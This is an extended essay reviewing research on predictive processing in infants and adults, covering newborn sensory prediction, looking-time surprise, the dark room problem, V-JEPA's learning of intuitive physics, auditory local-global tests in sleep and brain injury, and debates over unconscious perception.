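In 2015 Lauren Emberson, John Richards and Richard Aslin looked for prediction in the infant brain. Princeton University's *Infants use expectations to shape their brains* (2015) describes how they played infants aged five to seven months a honk or a rattle, then showed them a red cartoon smiley face. After a little over a minute, they began leaving out the face on about one trial in five. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, which rises where neurons are active. The infants' visual areas responded even when the face did not appear. The researchers also tested infants for whom the sound predicted nothing. According to Neuroscience News' *Expectations About the World Help Shape the Developing Brain*, these infants' visual areas did not respond to the sound.

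Xiao, Robertson and Emberson (2025), in *Evidence of Top‐Down Sensory Prediction in Neonates Within 2 Days of Birth*, adapted the experiment for sixteen newborns between 11 and 56 hours old. The babies slept through it in a relative's arms. They heard a woman's voice say "ba", and a white light shone on their closed eyes as the syllable ended. After 108 pairings, some blocks of the test session had only the sound. The visual cortex responded to the sound alone, by about one standard deviation. In another sixteen newborns, who had never received the sound and light together, the same sound produced no response there.

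The comparison between the two groups is the strongest part of the study, because the sounds were identical and only the learning differed. Oddly, six sounds without light produced a clear response, but six sounds with light produced none. Xiao and colleagues suggest that top-down signals may stop once real light arrives, and that six flashes may be too weak to register. Either could be true, but they proposed both after seeing the result. With only sixteen babies in the study, a replication would be more useful than either explanation.

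It is also unclear whether the response is a prediction of the light, an error because the light didn't come, or a learned reaction to the sound that involves no model of light. Kok and de Lange's illusory triangle had the same ambiguity. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* (Marais and Roche-Labarbe, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in recordings from adults. When an expected stimulus is missing, a brain wave follows within about a fifth of a second, and it may reflect either the prediction itself or an early check on whether anything arrived. Xiao and colleagues use "top-down" for any influence on sensory processing that does not come from the current input. They did not measure activity in higher areas of the cortex, so their study provides little evidence about whether newborns have the circuit that predictive coding describes.

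For *The origins of time*, Rambosson, Benis and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of how infants' brains predict *when* something will happen. Of more than 4,000 records, only eight studies qualified, with 228 infants from birth to nine months. In one study, researchers vibrated the palms of sleeping preterm babies at about 33 weeks of gestation and occasionally skipped a vibration. During the gap, blood flow in the touch area of the cortex fell if the earlier intervals had been regular and rose if they had been irregular. Prediction could explain a change in either direction, so the result is less informative than it looks. Each condition also had usable data from only about ten babies.

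Two-month-olds reacted to a tone that came too early when they were awake, but not when they were asleep. In another study, however, sleeping newborns noticed a missing beat in a drum pattern. By nine months there are signs of real forecasting. During a computerised game of peekaboo, activity built up in infants' brains before the face appeared. Rambosson and colleagues conclude that infants respond to regular timing from birth, but that nobody yet knows how the ability develops. No study followed the same infants over time, and few could separate prediction from ordinary sensory processing or from getting used to a stimulus.

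Electrical recordings have also produced a result that a simple version of predictive coding does not predict. In *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, Kouider, Long and colleagues (2015) played twelve-month-olds sounds that signalled which kind of picture would follow. Early in processing, expected pictures produced a larger response than unexpected ones, although a brain that cancels what it has predicted should respond to them less. Unexpected pictures produced the larger response only late in processing.

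Emberson later tested preterm infants at six months of age, counted from their due date, and found no response to missing pictures, as *Predictive brain signals mediate association between shared reading and expressive vocabulary* recounts. These infants therefore offer a chance to see what happens without that response. *A computational role for top–down modulation from frontal cortex in infancy* found that their frontal lobes still tracked prediction error as those of full-term infants did. In *The emergence of top-down, sensory prediction during learning in infancy*, Boldin, Geiger and Emberson locate the difference in the visual cortex, which changed during learning in full-term infants but not in preterm ones.

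Emberson suggests in Princeton University's *Premature babies don't use sensory-prediction brain process* (2017) that this may be one reason some preterm children later develop differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues support the idea with full-term infants in *Top-down sensory prediction in the infant brain at 6 months*, where the size of the response at six months correlated with vocabulary at 12 and 18 months. But being born early affects the brain in many ways, and a correlation with vocabulary could reflect general health or attention. Most preterm children also learn that hidden objects persist, so an infant can apparently build a world model without showing this response at six months.

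### Surprise or mere novelty

Most of what psychologists believe about infants' knowledge of the physical world comes from measuring how long infants look at things. If an infant looks longer at a ball that seems to have rolled through a wall, psychologists infer that she expected the wall to stop it. Infants also look longer when the number of toys behind a screen changes without explanation, and their brains respond differently when someone puts a pretzel to an ear instead of a mouth. Köster and colleagues interpret all of these as responses to prediction error.

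An older, simpler interpretation comes from Evgeny Sokolov, who proposed in the 1960s that the brain compares each stimulus with a stored trace of earlier ones and pays attention when they don't match. This requires a memory and a comparison, but no expectation about what happens next and no understanding of walls.

An experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman shows how hard it is to tell whether infants look longer at an event because it violates their expectations or because they like watching it. In 1985 the researchers let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they stood a box in its path, and the screen either stopped at the box or swung all the way through the place where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had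 seen that movement many times, so novelty alone can't be the reason. But Susan Rivera and colleagues later found that infants of about that age looked longer at the full swing even with no box there, so they may just like watching things move.

Infants' behavior after a surprising event is more revealing. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds either a ball that rolled down a ramp behind a screen and seemed to pass through a wall, or a toy car that seemed to hover without support. The infants preferred to play with that toy over a new one, and they learned more readily that it made a sound. They also tended to test the property that had surprised them, banging the ball and dropping the car. Novelty might explain why they chose the toy, but not why the two groups played differently. In later experiments by Jasmin Perez and Feigenson, infants who saw an explanation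 for the surprising event lost their extra interest in the toy.

So infants near their first birthday expect particular things of solid objects, and test the expectations that fail. But that is still some way from having a single model of the world. Five-month-olds may look longer when a hidden toy has vanished, yet most infants are about eight months old before they lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone cover. Köster and colleagues describe how infants who have just started walking will step straight off a 90-centimetre drop that they would refuse to crawl down. If one model of the drop guided everything they did, they should avoid it whether walking or crawling.

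Predictive processing can describe this as several models, each tied to what the infant can do, which later join up. But theories that base experience on a unified survey of a situation then need an account of how far the models must join. Looking times can't settle that, and *Beyond Infant's Looking* recommends adding electrical recordings. In nine-month-olds, for example, slow rhythms in brain activity grow stronger after unexpected events. Such recordings help show that a prediction error has occurred, but like looking times, they are weak evidence of which model produced it.

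### The dark room

Infants crawl towards things they can explore, such as a cupboard of saucepans. But if brains work to reduce prediction error, an infant should like a dark, silent room best, because nothing unexpected happens there. Philosophers call this conflict the dark room problem.

An infant who stayed in the dark for good would have very little prediction error, now or later. So the claim that brains reduce error in the long run doesn't explain why an infant opens the cupboard, even though opening it means accepting some error now to have less later.

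Friston, in a 2012 exchange with Christopher Thornton and Clark, answered that surprise depends on the creature's own model. People's bodies and brains expect food, warmth and company, so a long stay in an empty dark room is highly improbable for a person, who would soon feel this as hunger. In 2020 Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that this kind of answer is too easy to give, because whatever a creature does, someone can say afterwards that its model predicted it. Hunger also doesn't explain why a warm, dry infant who has just been fed heads for the saucepans.

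Active inference offers another answer through expected free energy, which is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, with lower scores better. Suppose our well-fed infant has no strong preferences about what she sees, so risk is zero everywhere. In the dark room, ambiguity and novelty are also zero, so the score is 0. The cupboard is a little ambiguous, say 0.2, but offers 0.6 of novelty, so it scores −0.4. A television showing random black and white dots has an ambiguity of ln 2, or 0.69, per dot. Once she knows the dots are random, she has nothing more to learn, so novelty is zero and the score is 0.69. She should choose the cupboard first, then the dark room, then the static.

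Infants tend to watch longest when events are moderately predictable. Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds objects that popped out of boxes in more or less predictable sequences. They used a statistical model to work out how improbable each event was, given what the infant had already seen. Measured in bits, the surprise of an event is 0.07 if its probability is 0.95, 1 if its probability is 0.5, and 5.6 if its probability is 0.02. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very improbable, and the researchers later found the same pattern with sounds.

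However, a moderately predictable sequence doesn't always offer something to learn. Each toss of a fair coin carries exactly 1 bit of information but doesn't help predict the next toss. In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues separated predictability from learning by estimating how much eight-month-olds could still learn from each sequence. The infants tended to look away when they had nothing more to learn from a sequence.

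This evidence favours curiosity over Friston's original answer, but it doesn't favour active inference over other theories of curiosity. Roboticists such as Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built learners that seek out whatever improves their predictions fastest, without mentioning free energy. *Statistical learning subserves a higher purpose* (Frost, 2025) treats learning regularities as a means of detecting what is new, which reverses the usual order. Köster and colleagues count curiosity as part of predictive processing because an infant who explores will predict better later, which is reasonable but changes what the theory claims. An infant who looks for errors she can learn from is doing more than avoiding error, so supporters of the theory should probably stop saying that avoiding error is all a brain does.

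### Where the first prediction comes from

An infant needs a model to make predictions, and she needs past input to build that model from experience. But according to predictive processing, she can perceive that input only by predicting it. Ward, Rutar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond the adult mind* that the theory in its current form, which describes an adult who already has past experience, doesn't allow an infant ever to make a first observation.

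They propose that infants begin with vague predictions, low in both precision and detail and with little or no hierarchy, which early experience rapidly changes. The rule from the berry example shows why vagueness would help. Suppose a newborn's brain expects faces to be 50 centimetres away, but with an enormous variance of 10,000. The first face is at 30 centimetres, and the reading has a variance of 100:

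estimate = 50 + [10,000 / (10,000 + 100)] × (30 − 50) = 30.2

The first observation almost completely overrides the original guess. It also reduces the variance to 99, so when a second face appears at 40 centimetres, the estimate moves only about halfway there, to 35.1. After two faces, the newborn's brain has a usable expectation.

This deals well with uncertainty about the right number, but the example assumes that the newborn's model already includes faces and distances. Ward and colleagues otherwise rely on structure learning, a set of operations that infants would use to turn a flat, vague model into a layered adult one. *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* says nobody has properly explained that process. Naming it makes the gap clearer, and perhaps easier to work on, but does not explain how the process works.

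In *The First Prior* (2021), Anna Ciaunica and colleagues look for the starting point before birth. They argue that a fetus already regulates its own body while inside another body that is regulating itself. Its earliest expectations would come from this shared regulation, the mother's rhythms, and touch against the wall of the womb. On this view, the infant's model and its input develop together, so there is no first observation by a finished infant. The body comes first, much as Seth would expect.

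The timing is plausible, since babies at an age when most are still in the womb showed different brain responses to regular and irregular gaps between vibrations on their palms. *The fetus/infant*, a paper on attachment that uses active inference, suggests a way to test a related idea: if learning about precision begins before birth, a mother's predictability during pregnancy should correlate with how strongly her newborn forms expectations. A fetus can learn rhythms and what happens when it kicks, but the womb is a poor place to learn about hidden balls because it contains no objects that roll behind others.

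Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants don't have to learn the basics, because people are born with several systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, number, space, and other people and their actions. The system for objects treats them as holding together, moving along continuous paths and affecting one another only on contact. In terms of predictive processing, evolution would have supplied the infant's first model, so the "past input" came mostly from the infant's ancestors. Friston has a weaker version of this idea. *The Predictive Processing Model of EMDR* illustrates it with a fish, whose body "expects" to be surrounded by water.

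To test whether belief in hidden objects depends on experience, researchers can raise chicks that never see an object become hidden, which they cannot do with children. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues raised chicks in virtual worlds shown on the walls of their enclosures. Some chicks never saw one object hide another, yet they searched for a hidden object in the right place. Other chicks grew up in a world where objects teleported while out of sight. They saw thousands of these violations and no normal cases, but still behaved as if objects stayed where they had gone.

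This is very strong evidence that chicks do not learn object permanence from experience after hatching. A chick that learned from its prediction errors should have come to expect objects to teleport. If chicks have a prior for object permanence, its precision is so high that evidence barely changes it, like the bodily targets that keep an animal from getting used to starvation.

How far this carries over to people is uncertain. A chick walks and feeds itself within about a day, so it may need more built in than an infant whose parents carry it for a year. Abilities that seem built in could also have been learned before the eyes open. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina during that time, and a predictive learner could train on them. So Spelke could be right about what newborns have, and Ciaunica could be partly right about when and how they acquired it.

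### Learning physics from video

A machine can show what can be learned through prediction, because its builders know what they put in. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere tested V-JEPA, a neural network trained on ordinary video. During training, part of each clip is hidden. The network turns the visible parts into an abstract description and uses it to predict the description it would have given the hidden part, rather than the missing pixels.

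Garrido and colleagues tested the network much as Baillargeon and Spelke tested infants. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object that goes behind a screen and is missing when the screen drops. They measured how far each clip departed from the network's predictions, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip departed further. On a standard set of clips the network scored 98%, where chance is 50%, but it stayed below 70% on two harder sets. It did well on clips that tested whether objects persist and keep their shape, and badly on some events that involve several objects, such as collisions. A version trained on one week of distinct video still beat chance. An infant awake for eight hours a day has seen that much by the age of three weeks.

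The network had no prior information about objects, and its results are the best evidence so far that a system can learn object permanence by prediction. Garrido and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that core knowledge must be hardwired. But networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance, so what a system predicts seems to matter as much as whether it predicts. This casts doubt on the idea that predicting raw input, as Rao and Ballard's network did, is enough.

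In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind reported that an earlier network, PLATO, could learn several physical concepts from as little as 28 hours of video. They had given it the outline of each object in advance, and similar networks without separate representations of objects did much worse. V-JEPA learned without such help, so it isn't strictly necessary, but PLATO's results suggest that it makes learning much quicker. An infant with a rough, inborn tendency to pick out objects might then learn most of the rest of its world model by prediction.

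There are reasons to be cautious about V-JEPA's score. It trained on videos in which people had already chosen something worth filming, and it processed them many times. In June 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues published a harder test with more realistic scenes. Most of the systems they tried performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. That shows a limit of the systems available in mid-2025, but not necessarily of prediction.

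A world model should also cover the consequences of action, which a system doesn't learn directly from watching. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained first on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The robot recordings enabled it to use what it had learned from video to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

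In infants, action may do more than that. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) describes an experiment with thirty six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. Those randomly assigned to practise moving around in a wheeled walker became better than the others at telling an object from its mirror image. Because the assignment was random, moving around must have caused the improvement, perhaps by showing the infants how things look from different sides.

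Other people supply much of the input as well. Chen and Monroy report that caregivers name more objects for infants who are sitting up than for those lying down, so a new skill changes what an infant can learn from. Fabry (2017), in *Predictive Processing and Cognitive Development*, thinks that error reduction can describe what happens in the brain of a child learning to read, but that a full explanation must also include the books and the teaching. Her point also applies to infants, who predict a world that adults have partly arranged for them, with toys at the right height and games of peekaboo at about the right level of difficulty.

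The chick results suggest an experiment that would separate what prediction can do from what animals do. Wood's group has already trained neural networks on simulated versions of what a chick sees in its enclosure. Someone could train a video predictor on the world in which objects teleport, and then test it as Wood and Spelke tested the chicks. If the predictor learned only from what it saw, it should predict that the next object will teleport too, whereas the chicks did not expect this despite having the same evidence.

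## Whether prediction can occur without experience

If an adult's brain can predict its sensory input while the person experiences nothing, prediction isn't enough for experience. Adults are a better starting point than newborns, whose brains predict within days of birth, because adults can say afterwards what they noticed. Researchers have looked for prediction without experience in sleep, in severe brain injury and in responses to pictures that people deny seeing. Most of the work on sleep and injury uses sound because, as *Automatic Sensory Predictions* explains, sound can reach the brain when someone's eyes are closed or their attention is elsewhere.

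### Two patterns in five tones

In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced a test that separates two kinds of prediction. Listeners hear five short tones in about two thirds of a second, then a pause, then five more. The first four tones in a series are always the same. In one type of block, most series end on a different tone:

AAAAB, AAAAB, AAAAB, AAAAB, AAAAA, AAAAB

Each B breaks a local pattern because it differs from the four tones before it. But anyone who has noticed that the series usually end in B expects it. AAAAA breaks the overall, or global, pattern, even though its five tones are identical.

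Suppose a block has 80 series of AAAAB and 20 of AAAAA. A learner that tracked only which tone follows which would count 320 steps from A to A and 80 from A to B, so after any A it would give B a probability of 0.2. A learner that tracked whole series would give B a probability of 0.8 in fifth place. On the logarithmic measure of surprise used earlier, the last tone affects these two learners in opposite ways:

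| Last tone | Surprise when tracking neighbouring tones | Surprise when tracking whole series |
|---|---|---|
| B (the usual ending) | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| A (the rare ending) | 0.22 | 1.61 |

In other blocks, AAAAA is the usual series and AAAAB is the rare one, so researchers can compare responses to each series when it is common and when it is rare.

In awake people, a local change produces the mismatch negativity, a brain wave that comes mainly from the auditory cortex and peaks 100 to 250 milliseconds after the odd tone. It appears even when listeners are busy with a visual task. A break in the global pattern produces the P3b, the late wave that Whyte and Smith simulated in their model of the workspace. The P3b lasts longer than the mismatch negativity, involves much more of the brain, and appears only when listeners pay attention and notice the break.

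Bekinschtein's team took the P3b as a sign of awareness for two reasons. First, to register that AAAAA is rare, a listener must keep track of earlier series over many seconds, and according to global workspace theory only conscious information lasts that long. Second, the P3b disappeared when healthy people failed to notice the global pattern. But the second reason concerns awareness of the pattern, not experience in general. Someone who daydreams through the test may hear every tone and still produce no P3b.

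### Patients who cannot answer

The team also tested eight patients with brain injuries. Four were in a vegetative state, in which people are sometimes awake with their eyes open but show no purposeful behaviour. The other four were minimally conscious, meaning they showed limited signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Three of the minimally conscious patients produced the late response, and none of the vegetative patients did.

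Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues (2012), in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, repeated the test with 49 patients, whom they asked to count the rare series in their heads. They report that only conscious patients produced the late response. The early response to a local change was more widespread:

| Group | Usable recordings | Recordings with a mismatch negativity |
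|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 8 | 7 |
| Conscious patients | 13 | 8 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 28 | 9 |
| Vegetative patients | 24 | 6 |

If the mismatch negativity reflects prediction, then a quarter of the vegetative recordings contain a prediction error from someone who shows no outward sign of awareness. The P3b seems to follow awareness more closely, but its absence is weak evidence that a patient is unaware, because even the conscious patients, as a group, did not produce a reliable P3b.

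The evidence that the P3b requires consciousness also depends on how researchers interpret the exceptions. In another sample of vegetative patients, two produced the late response, and both showed clear signs of consciousness within three or four days. Faugeras and colleagues think doctors had misclassified them. They may be right, but the patients could instead have regained consciousness during those days, in which case the late response came before awareness. *Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* links the late response to recovery, which fits both explanations.

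A study of coma patients poses a more direct challenge. Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (*Brain*, 2015) trained a program to distinguish the brain's responses to standard and deviant series. It beat chance in 10 of 24 coma patients, five of whom were sedated, slightly cooled and impossible to rouse. Tzovara and colleagues conclude that a deeply unconscious brain can detect global patterns. Naccache (2015) and other designers of the original test noted in a letter that the experiment used an adapted version of their design. The result suggests that a brain can register an overall pattern without the person being aware of it. It doesn't show that these patients produced a P3b, because the program could succeed by using any consistent difference between the recordings.

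In *Preserved feedforward but impaired top-down processes in the vegetative state*, Boly, Garrido and colleagues (2011) studied which way signals travel in the brain when an odd tone arrives. According to MDedge, they compared 22 healthy volunteers with 13 minimally conscious and 8 vegetative patients, and modelled how strongly each brain region influenced the others. The only significant difference between the vegetative patients and the volunteers was that the frontal cortex's influence on the temporal cortex, which contains the auditory areas, was impaired. In terms of predictive coding, errors still travelled up the hierarchy, but predictions did not travel down properly.

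In *Comment on "Preserved feedforward but impaired top-down processes in the vegetative state"*, Jean-Rémi King and colleagues disputed the finding. They pointed out that the data did not reproduce the classical mismatch negativity, and called for better recordings and statistics. Boly, Garrido and Gosseries (2011) answered each point in a published response and kept their interpretation. With only eight vegetative patients, the study could also have missed a weakness in the upward signals. If the finding is right, it suggests that consciousness needs downward predictions. It doesn't show that they are enough, since the patients who seemed to lack downward predictions also seemed to lack consciousness.

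### What the sleeping brain stops predicting

Healthy sleepers are easier to study because they can wake up and take the same test again. In *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, Strauss, Sitta and colleagues (2015) limited volunteers to four hours of sleep, then recorded the magnetic fields of their brains during a morning nap. The volunteers heard series of five vowels and pressed a button whenever they noticed a rare series. Of 31 people, 19 provided usable recordings from N2 sleep, the stage that follows drowsiness, and 9 from REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams.

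People who were drifting off still produced the late response while they kept pressing the button. It disappeared abruptly once they stopped, even in the lightest stage of sleep, and was also absent in N2 and REM sleep.

In waking people, the response to a local change had an early part within the first 100 milliseconds, a sharp peak at about 150, and a late part after about 240. Traces of the early and late parts remained during sleep, but the peak disappeared in both N2 and REM sleep.

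The remaining effect, a larger response to a new vowel, need not involve prediction. Cells that have just responded to vowel A four times respond less to it, which is called adaptation, while a new vowel, B, activates cells that have not been responding. The response to B is therefore larger than the response to another A would be, even if the brain expected nothing.

Strauss and colleagues separated adaptation from prediction with a second experiment on 11 people. The usual series of vowels alternated (ABABA), and the deviant series ended in a repetition (ABABB). One vowel followed a different one seven times out of eight, so a brain that predicts should respond more to the repetition, while a brain that only adapts should respond less or equally. Waking listeners responded more to the repetition, at about 150 milliseconds, but listeners in N2 sleep showed no significant difference.

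*Balancing Prediction and Surprise* reports that local mismatch responses survive in sleep, and typically under anaesthesia and in coma too. Strauss's second experiment suggests that, in sleep at least, much of the surviving response reflects adaptation rather than prediction, so sleep is a poor example of prediction without experience. The ability to predict sounds and awareness of them seem to fade together, as we would expect if the two were linked. But sleep also disrupts communication between brain areas in general, which could remove both without either depending on the other.

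Some prediction of sounds may continue during sleep. Strauss's sleepers had a brief, early response when a series of sounds broke a global pattern they had heard many times while awake, but not when the pattern was new to them. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the brain had stored the familiar series as a single unit, much like a word. *Selective preservation of prediction related signals* (2025) also found that sleepers retain some aspects of anticipation and lose others.

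If a sleeper in REM sleep shows no P3b when a pattern of vowels is broken, the missing wave suggests that she is unaware of the pattern, but not that she is unconscious. She may be dreaming, with a vivid experience of an argument in a kitchen, and her brain may be predicting a great deal about that kitchen.

### Simulating sleep with one precision setting

Whyte and colleagues reproduced the loss of the late response in a two-level active inference model. The lower level infers the current tone, and the upper level infers the type of series it belongs to. The model learned which type to expect over ten series, the last of which either followed the pattern or broke it. With its waking settings, the model produced an early wave like the mismatch negativity at the lower level and a late wave like the P3b at the upper level.

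To simulate sleep, Whyte and colleagues set a single parameter to 0.9, which lowered the precision of the upper level's beliefs about how one state leads to the next. They chose this parameter because earlier work links that kind of precision to noradrenaline, which is low in the brain during both REM and non-REM sleep. The late wave almost vanished, but the early wave remained.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model starts a series with a probability of 1 that it will end in B. The first four tones are A whatever the ending, so they give no evidence about it, and the model has to carry its prediction through four steps. If the model assumes a 0.99 chance at each step that the type of series stays the same, it still predicts B with a probability of 0.96 at the end, and a final A has a surprise of 3.2. If it assumes a chance of only 0.7, the probability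 of B falls to 0.51. A final A then has a surprise of 0.72, hardly more than the 0.67 of a final B, because the initial expectation of B has almost disappeared.

Whyte and colleagues concede that the model explains only why the late response disappears, and "does not in-itself explain why participants lose consciousness in parts of sleep". They use the same setting for REM and non-REM sleep, yet people dream much more in REM, so this setting can't be what removes experience.

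They suggest that another chemical, acetylcholine, explains the difference. It is low in non-REM sleep, which in the model would disconnect the upper level from the lower one. It is high in REM sleep, so the levels could communicate. The upper level's beliefs about what follows what would still be imprecise, which would make dreams bizarre. This proposal relies on the minimal theory's claim that a conscious estimate must be fit to guide choices, so it can't also be evidence for that claim.

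The simulation also fits Strauss's results less well than it first appears, because it keeps the early wave intact. Strauss and colleagues found that this wave's main peak vanished and only the parts they attribute to adaptation survived. Lowering the same kind of precision at the lower level wouldn't help, because it affects neither wave in this model. Strauss and colleagues mention Allan Hobson and Friston's suggestion that sleep reduces the precision of sensory errors, which might explain the loss of both waves.

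### When the best hypothesis stays unconscious

Hohwy proposed in 2012 that people consciously perceive whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. In 2020 the philosophers Krzysztof Dołęga and Joe Dewhurst argued that this explanation is incomplete, because a hypothesis can also have the highest posterior probability in unconscious perception. Their example, as Marvan and Havlík recount, is blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when urged to try, they can often distinguish shapes or colours there, grasp objects and cross a room without bumping into things.

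The brain of a patient with blindsight seems to form a hypothesis about an object in the blind area of her visual field, and the hypothesis is accurate enough to guide her hand. Her brain has apparently selected it over the alternatives, but she says she sees nothing. If the same selection can occur with and without experience, it can't be what makes a hypothesis conscious.

Marvan and Havlík also cite an experiment by Petra Vetter and colleagues on people with normal sight. Two squares flashing in turn can look like one square moving back and forth. Vetter's team flashed a target on the path between them, either in step with this illusory movement or out of step. People detected the target better when it was in step. At some of the faster flashing rates, this held even when they saw no movement, so their brains seem to have predicted the position of a moving square that they didn't experience.

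Marvan and Havlík also use the example of continuous flash suppression, which is less convincing. In this technique, bright changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for long periods. The hidden picture can still affect how people respond. Marvan and Havlík count the brain's representation of it as a winning hypothesis because it correctly matches what that eye receives. But the brain has to settle on one interpretation for both eyes, so Hohwy could reasonably say that this hypothesis lost.

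Some supporters of predictive processing instead tie consciousness to the updating of hypotheses. Marvan and Havlík cite congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music, in reply. Some people with amusia can't tell when a rhythm goes wrong, but their brains typically produce a normal mismatch response when it does. If that response reflects updating, the updating is unconscious. Strauss's work weakens this example a little, since part of a mismatch response can come from adaptation rather than updating.

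Marvan and Havlík conclude that predictive processing explains the preconditions of conscious perception. Prediction can resolve what an ambiguous picture shows and speed up the recognition of an expected one, but the brain may do both before anything becomes conscious. Their examples count against the claim that prediction is enough for experience, but leave open whether people could have experiences without prediction.

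### Is unconscious perception really unconscious?

This argument depends on the existence of unconscious perception, which some researchers doubt. In a typical masking experiment, a picture flashes for a few hundredths of a second and a pattern immediately covers it. People deny seeing the picture, but it can still speed up their response to a related picture. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a century of disagreement over what such results mean.

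It is hard to decide who was unaware. If researchers rely on what people say, they may count someone as unaware who caught a glimpse but was too cautious to report it. If they count as unaware only those who can't guess better than chance, they may wrongly exclude people whose correct guesses came from unconscious perception. One influential study treated anyone who scored below 60% as unaware, although chance was 50%. A person who scores 57% over many trials may be seeing something on some of them. Choosing only people who scored near chance doesn't solve the problem, because some of them could see a little but were unlucky in their guesses.

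In a newer method, people make two judgements and then choose the one they trust more, so a general reluctance to say "I saw it" can't affect the result. In one such experiment, whenever people could tell the stimuli apart, they were also aware of them. Some sceptics now argue that researchers should assume all perception is conscious until someone proves otherwise. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that even blindsight patients have faint, degraded experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing.

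If the sceptics are right, Dołęga and Dewhurst's argument loses its best examples, but supporters of predictive processing still have to distinguish the predictions that people experience from those they don't. Spinal reflexes also correct errors, and on the free energy view they do so by fulfilling predictions, yet few people would say that each reflex has its own experience.

### What else might be needed

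One possible condition is that only precise hypotheses become conscious. This would explain why people don't consciously see masked pictures or objects in a blind area, since both provide weak evidence. But Marvan and Havlík point out that people still see when their input is very unreliable. Someone in thick fog consciously sees a vague grey shape, while a precise reflex remains unconscious. Precision may affect which hypotheses become conscious, but something else must determine how much precision is enough.

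Hobson and Friston say that only the higher levels of the hierarchy matter for consciousness. This would explain why reflexes can involve prediction without experience, but people are conscious of colours and textures, which the visual system processes early. The proposal also fits poorly with masking experiments. Faugeras and colleagues cite evidence that the brain can process the meaning of words unconsciously, and meaning should be high in any hierarchy, though the sceptics would dispute that evidence too.

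Hohwy proposed in 2013 that a hypothesis becomes conscious when it enters the global workspace, and that this typically happens as the brain switches from working out what is there to acting on it. A masked picture may be too brief to enter the workspace. A blindsight patient rarely uses information from her blind area unless prompted, which suggests that this information has not entered the workspace either. Marvan and Havlík object that people see distant buildings and aeroplanes without acting on them. The minimal theory avoids this objection by requiring only that an estimate *could* guide a choice.

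Blindsight is a problem for that answer. When an experimenter asks whether the shape is a cross or a circle, the patient chooses between exclusive alternatives, and information from her blind area guides her choice. Whyte and colleagues could say that her estimate is too imprecise to count. That would be plausible if she did only slightly better than chance, but some patients answer certain questions correctly on the great majority of trials. Supporters of the minimal theory would have to show that these patients do see something, or that their estimates fail the condition in some other way.

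Another proposal is that the brain must monitor its own signals. Hohwy and Seth suggest that the brain predicts how reliable its sensory signals will be, and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans holds that a state becomes conscious when the brain learns to represent that state to itself. The proposal explains both cases well. The patient's brain has information about the cross but doesn't represent itself as having it, so her answer seems like a guess to her. A masked picture might likewise influence a response without the brain registering that it saw anything. But Marvan and Havlík argue that in Cleeremans's theory, states become conscious because the brain represents them to itself, whether or not it uses those representations to predict anything.

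Dołęga and Dewhurst prefer to add Dennett's multiple drafts theory to predictive processing. On this theory, the brain produces many competing versions of events, and there is no set point at which one becomes conscious. How conscious a version is depends on how much it influences memory, speech and behaviour. A masked picture gains little influence, and an object in a blind area gains some. The theory fits both cases easily, partly because it makes consciousness a matter of degree. Someone who thinks a faint pain is either felt or not will find that hard to accept.

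The predictive global workspace would make the extra condition part of predictive processing. But prediction errors are processed the same way inside and outside the workspace, so a content is still conscious because it spreads widely, as in the original workspace theory.

### Before and after birth

The age at which a child first has experiences may depend on which of these conditions are required. If forming a winning hypothesis were enough, a newborn whose brain predicts would already have experiences. If the brain also has to monitor its own states, an infant might learn by prediction for months before she experienced anything.

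In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for an adult marker of awareness in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months by showing them masked faces for varying lengths of time. In adults, early brain responses to such pictures grow steadily the longer the picture is shown. A later response, at about 300 milliseconds, stays small until the picture is shown for long enough to be visible, then grows sharply. All three groups of infants had a late response with this pattern. It was weak and began at around 900 milliseconds in the five-month-olds, and was stronger and began at around 750 in the older infants.

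This is good evidence that infants' brains treat a visible face differently from one shown too briefly to see, but weaker evidence that infants experience the face. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* that when people have to report what they perceive, researchers can mistake processing that follows awareness for awareness itself. Infants make no reports, but a visible face could still attract attention or enter memory, and either might produce a late wave. The comparison also assumes that a wave at 900 milliseconds in an infant serves the same function as one at 300 milliseconds in an adult.

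Bekinschtein's test works at much younger ages because an infant only has to listen. Rambosson and colleagues describe a study in which three-month-olds responded to both local and global violations, through partly different brain systems. The response to global violations included a long, late phase with sources in the left frontal cortex. Julia Moser and colleagues found that newborns also responded to broken global patterns, but only in an active state, which the researchers judged from heart rate. In 2021 the same group reported that, among 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks of gestation, those older than 35 weeks reliably detected the global pattern. The group took this to support conscious processing before birth.

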